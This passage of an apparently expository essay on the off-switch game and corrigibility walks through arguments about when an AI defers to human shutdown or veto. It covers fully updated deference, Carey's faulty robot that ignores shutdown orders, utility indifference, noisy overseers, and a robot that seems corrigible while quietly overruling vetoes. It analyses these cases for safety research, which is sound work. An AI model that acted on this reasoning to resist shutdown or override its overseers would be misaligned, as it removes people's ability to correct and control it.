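Arbital argues that designers could not rescue the proposal by making the AI believe that it cannot learn any more, because this belief conflicts with the AI's reasons for deferring. The AI defers because it thinks that what humans do depends on which function is right, so it can learn from watching them. If humans would behave the same way whichever function was right, their behaviour would have to suit all the candidates fairly well for the AI to accept it, and the AI could probably find something that suits every candidate even better. If no observation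 could settle which function is right, the AI would maximise the probability-weighted average of the functions, as if it had a single fixed goal.

Arbital uses T for the utility function that the AI would have after learning everything it could, and V for what humans really value. If T is close to V, the designers have solved the larger problem of giving an AI the right goals. If T is far from V, the AI has the same incentive to resist as one given T as its goal from the start. It also has an incentive to stop its designers from correcting the learning rule that leads to T.

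### Replies to the objection

In a reply printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell says that staying on to observe is itself an action the robot can propose. If the robot is unsure whether the human would allow this, because it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should ask. He sees no problem with continued observation that is guaranteed to be harmless.

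This reply is right if the human always vetoes exactly those actions that are bad by the robot's standard. Deferring then weakly dominates, even though the proposed action is to go on learning. But the humans in Arbital's example don't meet that condition, so the off-switch theorem doesn't cover them. They pursue something that is only fairly good by the correct function as the AI understands it. In the table, pressing the button would replace 100 with 70, so from the AI's point of view pressing it could be a mistake.

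Yudkowsky replies to Russell that the AI will stop exploring before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth having. Likewise, in the hotel example with a cost of 0.1, Rob stops asking at a standard deviation of 5.8, and his remaining uncertainty no longer affects what he does.

The podcast host Daniel Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a robot would eventually learn everything that human behaviour could teach it. Hadfield-Menell replied that the robot would not need an off switch if its designers had set up the inference correctly and it had truly resolved its uncertainty. He added that the learning might never end if people's preferences drift.

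Drift in Alice's preferences can restore Rob's incentive to ask. Suppose his uncertainty about the hotel is down to σ = 2, but its value to Alice changes by random daily steps with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so after 30 days his standard deviation is the square root of 4 + 30, or about 5.8, and asking is again worth 0.1. He would then check with her roughly once a month. This works only if his model allows for drift. If he assumes her tastes are fixed, he will not become less certain, however much they change.

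Hadfield-Menell's first point can be extended into a more general defence of utility uncertainty. If the robot's prior includes the truth and its model of human behaviour is correct, it will resist shutdown only when it expects shutdown to be worse for the human by her own standards, and it isn't clear that she should then want it to give in. A harmful result requires T to be far from V, which means that somebody has specified the prior or the model of behaviour badly. The objection would then be about specification, which is a problem for almost any approach to building safe AI.

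This defence seems correct but limited. People want an off switch partly as insurance against bad specification, and uncertainty about the objective looked attractive because it seemed to give the robot a reason to accept correction even if its designers had made mistakes. According to the argument from fully updated deference, the robot loses that reason as it learns, so the designers still need a learning rule that converges on what the human wants.

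How soon it runs out depends on the stakes. If every value in the hotel example were a million times larger, Δ would also be a million times larger at the same ratio of mean to standard deviation. At the ratio that gave one ten-millionth, Δ would be about 0.1, enough to justify asking if the question reduces the payoff by less than that. A robot making decisions with enormous stakes should therefore keep asking for much longer than one booking hotels. That might be enough for somebody who needs AI systems to defer only for a limited period, provided that the systems' uncertainty is well calibrated during that time.

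Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely bad specification is. Russell thinks the MIRI example works only because its prior gives zero probability to everything except a few absurd human goals. He adds that if a robot maximised a slightly wrong utility function, and the human got 99.9 per cent of the attainable utility, she would probably still be far better off than she could be unaided. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. According to the post, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

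### A robot with a sign error

A small mistake is enough to produce such a model. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analyses a game in which a programmer may have got one sign wrong. A human recommends actions to a robot, which decides whether to follow them. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ.

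The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9. Otherwise it has 2 + 52θ and does not know that this formula might be wrong. The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ.

In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50 and contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. The payoff in the other 95 per cent is at most 2, which contributes at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever policy the human follows.

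Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the robot has started on the risky path but before the damage occurs. The faulty robot still ignores the order because it estimates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0.

This robot remains uncertain throughout about what the human wants, but only about whether the risky action is good or very good, like a Rob whose prior runs from 5 to 15. Both robots are certain that the action's utility is positive, and this one is wrong. More evidence about θ will not help, because the error is in the formula that turns θ into utility.

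Carey next hard-codes the robot to shut down when the human tells it to. The human can now recommend the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, order a shutdown. A working robot follows the recommendation and produces a value of 1, while a faulty one shuts down and produces 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The faulty robot's beliefs are as bad as before, but it now obeys the shutdown order regardless of them.

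Carey argues that a hard-coded shutdown depends on less code being right than the off-switch theorem does. The theorem protects people only if the prior, the utility function and the robot's classification of actions are all free of critical errors. A shutdown module might contain bugs too, and any safety method fails if its designers make a bad enough mistake, but the module could be small enough to verify separately. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe systems with such a module within the CIRL framework, so the proposal would supplement value learning rather than abandon it.

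### Designs that do not rely on information

With a hard-coded shutdown, the robot's deference doesn't depend on the value of information once the human presses the button, but its other incentives still apply before then. In another version of Carey's game, the robot can take a route that gives the human no chance to order a shutdown. The faulty robot takes it, and the expected value of the game is negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either, because the working robot then shuts down too and benefits no one.

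Utility indifference, the method behind the indifferent robot of Soares and colleagues, adjusts the robot's rewards to compensate it for shutdown, so that it gains nothing by preventing it. In Carey's simple version, once the human can press the button, the robot receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. The method doesn't require the human to be rational or the robot to learn anything from her. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the indifference result applies to a setting in which the robot cannot get any more information about utility.

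But a very small reward can change an indifferent robot's behaviour. If avoiding the button has a slight cost, Carey's faulty robot accepts shutdown, and the human can again achieve 0.9. If avoiding it has a slight benefit, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's components, the robot avoids it and the expected value is negative. Carey argues against making the robot defer whenever it is indifferent, because a robot that was always exactly indifferent to shutdown would then have to defer whenever the human could press the button, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

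Several recent proposals make deference a separate part of the robot's objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines five terms: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and ordinary usefulness. The deference term is 1 if the robot waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. Its weight is large enough that no gain in usefulness can outweigh failing to wait.

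Suppose that Rob's objective has only the first and last terms. His task utility lies between −60 and 60 and has a weight of 1, while deference has a weight of 100. Booking without asking reduces the deference part of his objective by 200 and can improve the task part by at most 120. So he asks even if he is certain that Alice will approve or thinks that her answer will be wrong. Nayebi proves that a robot with the full objective waits whenever it can, whatever it and the human know and however error-prone the human is.

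The same robot would also wait for the random breaker, even though booking at once would be better for Alice on average. It defers whether or not the answer is informative, so an uninformative answer gives it no reason to stop deferring. Nayebi shows that a robot can accept correction without producing a good result for the human, and vice versa. To prove that the human benefits on average, he has to assume that she switches the robot off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that an immediate shutdown would not be harmful in expectation.

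In Nayebi's design, somebody must still specify the deference term correctly. A sign error there would be disastrous too, but a rule that rewards waiting is far simpler than a description of everything Alice wants. In this respect the design resembles Carey's small module, except that it works through the robot's objective instead of overriding it. Unlike the off-switch game, it also includes a reward for deferring that a designer has chosen in order to control the robot.

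*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates. The off-switch result, by contrast, requires an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which the paper describes as a difficult open problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. It concerns when to use limited human oversight, and its robot does not try to learn the human's reward function.

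Another approach, proposed by Thornley, is to give the robot incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. An indifferent agent would acquire a preference if one of the outcomes became slightly better, but an agent with incomplete preferences need not, so a trivial benefit from avoiding the shutdown button would not necessarily give it a reason to do so. Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal generally has a reason to reduce the chance that humans will override it, and that this incentive reverses for an agent that is genuinely uncertain of its objective. He notes that his argument assumes complete preferences and so does not apply to Thornley's proposal.

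## The second condition: the human's decision must be informative

However unsure Rob is about the hotel, he gains nothing by waiting if Alice's decision has no connection with what the hotel is worth to her. The random breaker illustrated this for one prior, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a short general argument. Suppose that the switch lets an action through with a fixed probability p, whatever the value of U_a. Deferring is then worth

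p × E[U_a] + (1 − p) × 0

This is a weighted average of what Rob expects from acting and what he gets from switching off, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At best it equals the larger one, which happens if the switch is certain to do what Rob would have done anyway, or if E[U_a] is 0.

More uncertainty doesn't make waiting for the breaker more worthwhile. A prior from −4,000 to 4,020 has the same midpoint of 10 as the original hotel prior, so waiting is still worth 4 less than booking at once.

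### A certain robot and a fallible human

As before, if Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10, he should not defer to an Alice who makes mistakes. If she wrongly vetoes 5 per cent of such hotels, deferring is worth 9.5, so Δ = −0.5.

To cover the cases in between, write π(U_a) for the probability that the human allows the action when its utility is U_a. Deferring is worth E[π(U_a)U_a]. Subtracting the better of E[U_a] and 0 gives

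Δ = min(−E[U_a(1 − π(U_a))], E[U_a π(U_a)])

where the expression before the comma is the gain over acting at once and the one after it is the gain over switching off. A robot that is certain of U_a has nothing to average. Its incentive is −U_a(1 − π(U_a)) if U_a is positive and U_a π(U_a) if U_a is negative, and neither can be above zero. The preprint of *The Off-Switch Game* prints these two cases the wrong way round. With U_a = 10 and a 5 per cent error rate, the printed version gives 9.5, which is the value of deferring and not the incentive. The slip doesn't affect the paper's conclusion about certain robots.

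By the formula for Δ, if Rob would otherwise book, his gain from deferring is the probability of a veto multiplied by the average loss on the bookings that Alice vetoes. So he should defer only if those bookings are bad on average, which means that learning of a veto would change his mind. Likewise, a robot inclined to switch itself off should defer only if the human's approval would persuade it to act. The decision can't change the robot's mind if the robot is already certain of U_a, or if a random breaker makes the decision.

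### The noisily rational human

Most people are neither perfectly rational nor random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the middle ground with a noisily rational human, who errs at random but less often when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

where β measures how noisy she is. If β is 10, Alice approves a hotel worth 10 to her 73 per cent of the time and one worth 30 about 95 per cent of the time. As β approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit her decision approaches a coin toss.

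Rob's incentive to defer to her splits into two parts. By the definition of covariance, for a prior with mean μ,

E[π(U_a)U_a] = μE[π(U_a)] + Cov(U_a, π(U_a))

Let C be the event that Alice corrects Rob, meaning that she overrules what he would have done by himself. If μ is positive he would have booked, so C is a veto, and if μ is negative C is an approval. Subtracting the better of μ and 0 then gives, in both cases,

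Δ = Cov(U_a, π(U_a)) − |μ| Pr(C)

This holds for every prior. If the prior is normal with standard deviation σ, one more step turns the covariance into a slope. The density f of a normal distribution satisfies (u − μ)f(u) = −σ²f′(u), and integrating by parts shows that the covariance equals σ²E[π′], where π′ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U_a. The result is Theorem 2 of the paper:

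Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

(The proof sketch in the preprint again swaps the cases of positive and negative μ, but the theorem itself is right.)

σ²E[π′] measures how strongly the human's choice tracks U_a, scaled by Rob's uncertainty about U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain |μ| Pr(C) as the loss Rob would expect if the corrections were random. In the original hotel example, with its uniform prior and a rational Alice, the covariance is 12 and the expected loss from random corrections is 10 × 0.4 = 4, so Δ is 8. The breaker overrules Rob just as often, so the expected loss is also 4, but its covariance is 0 and Δ is −4. The 12-unit difference between Alice and the breaker is the covariance between her decision and the hotel's value.

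This strongly supports the informational explanation. A human overseer can affect the robot's incentive only through the covariance or through how often she overrules the robot, and a sensor with the same pattern of errors would produce the same values for both.

### How much noise Rob can tolerate

The table uses a normal prior with mean 10 and standard deviation 20.

| β | Chance that Alice approves a hotel worth 10 | Tracking, σ²E[π′] | Cost of random corrections | Δ |
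|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.04 | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.62 | 3.52 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 62% | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0 |
| 40 | 56% | 2.33 | 4.41 | −2.08 |
| No limit | 50% | 0 | 5 | −5 |

As Alice becomes noisier, her decisions track the hotel's value less closely and she also overrules Rob more often. He should stop deferring when β reaches 20. In general, with a normal prior and a noisily rational human, deferring is the best choice exactly when

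β < σ² / (2|μ|)

At the boundary, multiplying the prior by the probability of a veto gives a curve that is symmetric around zero. The bookings Alice vetoes are therefore worth zero on average, so a veto leaves Rob indifferent about booking. With more noise, she mostly vetoes good hotels. At β = 20 she also makes the right decision 69 per cent of the time, exactly as often as Rob would if he always booked. Under these assumptions, he should defer to her if and only if she is right more often than his own best guess would be.

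Tracking can be low even when the human isn't confused. For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)] divided by β, which is small if she nearly always gives the same answer. An overseer who approves nearly every proposal therefore tells the robot little, even if nearly every proposal deserves approval. The tracking term must also be positive, because a reliably wrong human would be informative only to a robot free to do the opposite of what she decided.

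### A toddler in a self-driving car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply their result to an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. There is little uncertainty about the car's objective, which is to drive safely to school, and the toddler would struggle to notice a driving fault, let alone respond to it properly. The problem is the child's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

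Suppose finishing the trip is worth an average of 100 more than stopping, and the car's uncertainty about this value has a standard deviation of 20. The car should defer only to a passenger whose β is below 2. If the toddler presses the switch on half of all trips, regardless of how the car is driving, deferring reduces the expected value of a trip by 50.

The noisily rational model fits the toddler less well than it seems to, because the model's errors become rarer as the stakes rise. A passenger with a β of 10 would wrongly stop a trip worth 100 only about once in 22,000 trips. But a toddler, or an adult who can't follow what a complicated system is proposing, doesn't become more careful when the trip is important, because neither can tell that the stakes are high. Designers also can't simply assume a convenient kind of human. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that biology,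 training and upbringing limit how people behave in assistance games, so a person can convey only so much about what she wants at any given point.

### Other patterns of error

The hotel example becomes more realistic if Alice can make different kinds of mistake at different rates. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the normal prior and the noisily rational human. They argue that five numbers settle what the robot should do:

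| Number | Meaning | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the action is good | 0.6 |
| g | Average utility of a good action | 30 |
| b | Average utility of a bad action | −20 |
| r_g | Probability that the human decides correctly if the action is good | 1 |
| r_b | Probability that she decides correctly if it is bad | 1 |

Acting is worth pg + (1 − p)b, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth

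p × r_g × g + (1 − p) × (1 − r_b) × b

The first product covers the good actions Alice allows, and the second covers the bad actions she fails to stop. (The theorem as printed has r_b where the proof correctly has 1 − r_b.) If she errs 5 per cent of the time on good and bad actions alike, deferring is worth 17.1 − 0.4 = 16.7, so Rob should still defer. He should stop deferring only if her error rate is above about 31 per cent.

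When the two error rates differ, how often Alice is right is no longer a good guide to whether Rob should defer. An overcautious Alice who rejects every bad hotel and half of the good ones is right 70 per cent of the time, but deferring to her is worth only 9, so Rob should book without deferring. A lenient Alice who approves every good hotel and rejects only one bad one in ten is right 64 per cent of the time, yet deferring to her is worth 10.8. Her vetoes are rare, but they help Rob because she only ever rejects bad hotels.

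Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they present it as covering arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of irrationality. The formula gives the right answer only if the human's chance of error doesn't depend on how good or how bad the action is. Suppose the hotel is worth 2 or 58 with probability 0.3 each, and −20 with probability 0.4, and Alice approves it only when it is worth 58. Her five numbers are the same as those of the overcautious Alice, so the formula values deferring at 9. The true value is 0.3 × 58 = 17.4, because her only mistake is rejecting the hotel when it is worth 2. The formula also undervalues deferring to a noisily rational human, whose mistakes are most common when the action's value is near zero. The covariance formula needs no such restriction, because it uses the whole pattern of the human's decisions.

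Game theory normally assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues replace an erring human with a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Whenever the human errs, she and the robot are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so this method might seem to bring a conflict of interest back into the game. Wängberg and colleagues therefore regard the off-switch game as non-cooperative, since a robot that thinks the human is too irrational to know what is good for her will not let her decide.

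But the conflict comes from how the game is represented. The value of deferring depends only on the probabilities of the human's decisions and the resulting utilities, so it makes no difference whether a mistaken veto comes from confusion or hostility. Nobody in this version offers a payment, hides an action or adjusts an incentive to align the two players' interests. If the human really had opposed interests, knowing that would affect Δ only by helping the robot predict her errors.

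### Noise, blurred distinctions and several goals at once

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a human who deliberately minimises her own utility is a counterintuitive model of irrationality. They also point out that the robot in that version doesn't learn anyone's preferences. In their game, a human first sends the robot a message of choices she has made, for instance that she prefers a risotto with more butter to one with less. The robot infers her tastes from these choices. It then compares a new recipe with the best one she knows, and it can go ahead with the new one, do nothing or let her decide.

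One way the human might fall short of full rationality is that random noise affects her comparisons. The results in this case match those of the original paper, including the result that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a noisy human.

In the other case, the human makes no random errors but can't tell apart two options whose utilities are close. Suppose Alice can't distinguish values less than 5 apart, and Rob knows that a hotel is worth 3 to her. If he asks, she can't say whether she prefers the hotel to nothing. Benavoli and colleagues represent the payoff from asking her as the pair of possible results, 3 and 0, each reduced by a small penalty for imprecision, so Rob does better by booking without asking. If the hotel is worth 10, she can tell that it is better than nothing, and Rob has no reason to avoid asking. By the paper's own proposition, then, a robot with no uncertainty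 can leave the switch alone if the human errs only in close cases. The paper's conclusion that a robot must be uncertain to defer to a boundedly rational human holds for the noisy human but not for this one.

The extension to incomparable options drops an assumption that the off-switch game and its other variants share, that a single number U_a measures the action's value to the human. Suppose Alice cares about comfort and price but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. A more comfortable and more expensive hotel is then neither better nor worse than the one she usually books, so the robot can't learn the sign of a single number U_a from her veto. Benavoli and colleagues show that if she is rational and the robot is uncertain, neither acting nor doing nothing is clearly better than deferring. They can't show that deferring is the best choice, because many of the comparisons have no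 answer. They expect a robot to defer more often in such cases, because several utilities are harder to learn than one, but they don't prove it.

A signalling game is a standard way to study someone who has private information and might gain by misrepresenting it. Here the robot maximises the human's payoff, so honesty is always her best choice, at least when random noise doesn't distort her decisions. Communication costs matter more, because they remove the last reason a robot with no uncertainty has to defer, even to a perfectly rational human, as in the hotel example with a cost for asking.

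In 1,000 simulated games, Benavoli and colleagues gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons and four methods of inference. Three methods kept track of uncertainty and led to similar decisions. The fourth used only the most probable utility function, as they say an ordinary neural network would, and with it the robot never deferred. Their proposition already implied this result, so the simulations illustrate the theory more than they test it.

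### Obedience and inference

All of this assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the human's errors. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the robot must learn her preferences from her orders, using a model that may be wrong. In each round the human orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or picks another. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a hotel might be price, distance and noise. The robot can see the features, but only the human knows the weights.

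Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she always orders the best action, her latest order is best under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, so the robot has no reason to choose anything else. If she sometimes errs, a robot that has seen enough orders can recognise her mistakes, and eventually it obeys only when the order is the best action. The less rational she is, the more the robot gains by disobeying in the long run, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

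These results assume that the robot's list of features is right. Milli and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations with ten actions, ten features that mattered to the human, and a noisily rational human with a β of 2. The robot used the feature weights that made the human's past orders most probable, and the researchers varied the number of features in its model. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could end up with less reward than a robot that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still did better than blind obedience and eventually reached the greatest possible advantage.

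To see how the two mistakes differ, suppose that Rob books hotels for Alice and his model includes price and distance but not noise. Alice turns down cheap, central hotels above nightclubs. Nothing in Rob's model explains this, so he puts it down to error and books one for her. If his model included an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the lobby, he might briefly think that she disliked red, but he would do as she asked while further orders corrected him. More evidence can't correct a missing feature, just as it can't correct the sign error in Carey's game. A missing feature also makes Alice's decisions look least informative precisely when she knows something that Rob doesn't.

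Misjudging β can also make Rob choose wrongly. If Alice's β is really 10 but Rob thinks it is 40, he calculates an incentive of −2.08 and books without asking, when deferring would have gained 2.10. This mistake doesn't affect the choices of the robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations, because a different β rescales all of its estimated weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It can affect the theoretically optimal robot, which uses β to decide how far Alice's orders should outweigh its prior. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that a rougher method may be safer than the optimal one.

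They also give the robot a way to notice that features are missing. It obeys all of the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether weights fitted to that order alone would recommend the same action. If its list of features is adequate, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were. The test can detect that the human cares about something outside the model, but it can't identify what.

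### Value of information in language-model assistants

Recent experiments have applied the same calculation to assistants built on language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) starts from assistance games and describes a method called REVOIR. Given an ambiguous request, the model lists several possible meanings and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected result, after accounting for the burden of asking, is better than that of acting at once.

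One test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given descriptions of other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for users it had seen described and 56 per cent for new users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

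In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that valued any reduction in uncertainty about what the user meant. With a small model and the highest message limit, that version asked 9.1 questions on average and scored 0.536 out of 1 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. This fits Good's theorem, under which information has no value if it wouldn't change the decision. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked only 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections. Similarly, Rob would have less reason to ask before booking if Alice could cancel the hotel for free.

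The researchers also made the simulated user inattentive, so that one reply in five was something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still scored highest with both models tested when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer. This is a fairly gentle test of the second condition. Such a reply is plainly uninformative, so the assistant wastes a question but isn't misled, whereas a mistaken veto looks just like a correct one. The assistant was also free to decide for itself after the user replied, and language models played the users throughout.

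Such a method is only as good as the model's estimate of what an answer will be worth. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a guessing game that mixed animals with diseases, with a penalty of 0.2 per question, it averaged −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. An assistant with accurate beliefs would not expect to lose by following this rule, since it could always decline to ask. The most likely reason for the loss is that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that the models' confidence was less accurate for diseases than for animals.

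## Why valuing information is not the same as deferring

The language-model assistants in these experiments asked the user a question, heard the reply, and then did whatever they judged best. In the off-switch game, Rob gives up that last step: once he has proposed the hotel, Alice's answer takes effect regardless of what he concludes from it. Neth argues that wanting information is therefore less closely linked to deferring than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. A robot can satisfy every assumption of Good's theorem and still not defer. If it violates some of those assumptions, it may not want the information at all.

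### Listening without obeying

In Neth's example, Rob is more confident than before. His prior for the hotel's value is uniform from −10 to 90, so he is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like it, and booking at once is worth 40. If she always answers correctly, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, or 0.5 more.

Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

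0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40 when ε is above about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then does better to book without asking. Neth notes that an answer could mislead because Rob might mishear it, or because Alice might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or have strategic reasons for giving a false impression. He doubts that designers could solve the problem by making Rob certain that people never mislead. A robot with such a poor model of people would do badly at many real tasks, so people would probably not use it for anything important. It would also do badly at the board game Diplomacy, where players bluff and break alliances.

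The figure of 1.2 per cent depends on the prior. With G again standing for the expected gain from good hotels and B for the expected loss from bad ones, deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εB and booking is worth G − B, so deferring is better than booking if

ε < B / (G + B)

For the original prior from −40 to 60, this gives the earlier limit of 31 per cent. For Neth's prior, the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. A prior from −2 to 98 lowers it to about 0.04 per cent. Unless Alice is perfectly reliable, some prior is confident enough to make Rob stop deferring.

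Neth then sets ε at 2 per cent and considers a third option, in which Rob hears Alice's answer but keeps the final choice.

| What Rob does | Alice never misleads | Alice misleads 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Books at once | 40 | 40 |
| Defers | 40.5 | 39.68 |
| Listens, then chooses | 40.5 | 40 |

If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, her veto raises Rob's probability that the hotel is bad from 10 per cent to about 84 per cent. But a good hotel is worth 45 on average and a bad one is worth −5, so booking after a veto is still worth about 2.8. Rob would book whatever Alice said, so her answer is worth nothing to him.

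Good's theorem still holds here, because it compares choosing now with choosing later from the same options. Deferring takes away one of Rob's options, which is to hear a veto and book anyway. His incentive to defer therefore has two parts:

Δ = value of the information − value of the freedom to overrule

Δ is what Rob gains by listening before he chooses, minus what he loses by letting Alice's answer take effect automatically. For a robot that satisfies Good's assumptions, neither the gain nor the loss can be negative. When Alice never misleads, Δ is 0.5 − 0. When she misleads 2 per cent of the time, it is 0 − 0.32.

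The freedom to overrule is worthless exactly when

E[U_a | veto] ≤ 0 ≤ E[U_a | approval]

Deferring is worth the same as listening only if Alice's verdict is always a choice that Rob would be content to make himself after hearing it.

In Neth's example, Rob has no reason to avoid or seek Alice's answer, because the game has only two options and two answers. If a yes would lead him to book the hotel and a no would lead him to drop it, he loses nothing by deferring to her. For him to want her answer and still refuse to defer, either a yes must lead him to drop the hotel and a no to book it, or Alice must be able to tell him more than yes or no.

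Suppose Rob can also hear whether Alice hesitates. She hesitates over every mistaken veto and half of the correct ones. Rob should then drop the hotel after a firm veto and book it after a hesitant one. Listening is worth 40.245, compared with 40 for booking at once and 39.68 for deferring. Rob therefore has a reason to ask every time, and he usually does what Alice says, but he overrules her on about one proposal in fifteen. People who watched him for a week might well conclude that his off switch worked. Neth describes a robot's incentive to listen as "cold comfort" if the robot may then ignore what it hears.

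### When to let someone else decide

Philosophers have asked a similar question about experts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use her probabilities than your own. The paper compares this to giving her power of attorney, and calls the principle Value. The expert still pursues your goals, just as Alice's veto serves the goal she shares with Rob.

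Under Reflection, the best-known older principle, you should adopt an expert's opinions as your own once you learn what they are. This fails if the expert is modest, that is, not certain that she is the expert. If you suppose that she is the expert, you must be certain of that, but adopting her opinions would leave you uncertain. Most human overseers would presumably be modest, and it would be strange if that alone made it impossible to defer to them.

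In one of the paper's examples, you think two possibilities are equally likely. If the first is true, the expert is 90 per cent confident of it, and if the second is true, she is 80 per cent confident of it. You can't satisfy Reflection, but you should clearly let her bet for you, because she always favours the truth. Some philosophers have weakened Reflection so that you adopt only the opinions she would have after learning that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this version is too weak, because it allows you to defer to someone who is always 80 per cent confident of the false possibility and would lose every bet she made for you.

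They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Total Trust requires that whenever you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate is also at least t, and likewise for "at most". In the off-switch game, the quantity is U_a and the threshold is 0. If Alice approves the hotel when she estimates its value at 0 or more, then Rob must estimate it at 0 or more after an approval and at 0 or less after a veto. This is the condition under which his freedom to overrule her is worthless. Neth's Rob fails it because his estimate after a veto is still 2.8.

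Rob needs only a small part of Total Trust, because the game involves one quantity and one threshold. He could meet that condition for hotels but not for train times. Dorst and colleagues note that most deference is limited in this way. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

They also prove that Value is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. So if a robot expects its estimates to be more accurate than its overseer's on one of these measures, there is some decision it would rather make itself, even if the two want the same thing.

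Value compares the expert's opinions with the ones you have before hearing hers. You might do better still by hearing her opinion and then deciding for yourself. In another example from the paper, there are four equally likely cases, and the answer to some question is yes in only the first two. The expert is certain of yes in the first case, certain of no in the fourth, and 60 per cent confident of yes in the second and third. If you hear her say "60 per cent", you should be only 50 per cent confident of yes.

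Suppose you are offered a bet that wins 45 if the answer is yes and loses 55 if it is no. On your own, you would decline and get 0. The expert would accept in the first three cases, so letting her decide is worth (45 + 45 − 55)/4 = 8.75. If you could hear how confident she was and then decide yourself, you would accept only when she was certain, which is worth 45/4 = 11.25.

A robot that values its overseer's information would defer to her if that were the only way to benefit from what she knows. If it could hear her opinion and still make the decision itself, it would prefer that. An off switch that works only because the robot has no other way to consult its overseer could therefore stop working once the robot can ask her how confident she is.

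### Robots that would rather not know

Neth's other objection is that Rob may not want the information. Good's theorem assumes that Rob maximises expected utility and is certain that he will update correctly, and Neth gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Easwaran (2026) has since extended it in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain the theory by rewriting expected utility as the utility of the worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's rule replaces each probability x with r(x), where r is an increasing function from 0 to 1. If r(x) = x², for example, a 50 per cent chance of an improvement counts for only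 25 per cent, so the worst case matters more.

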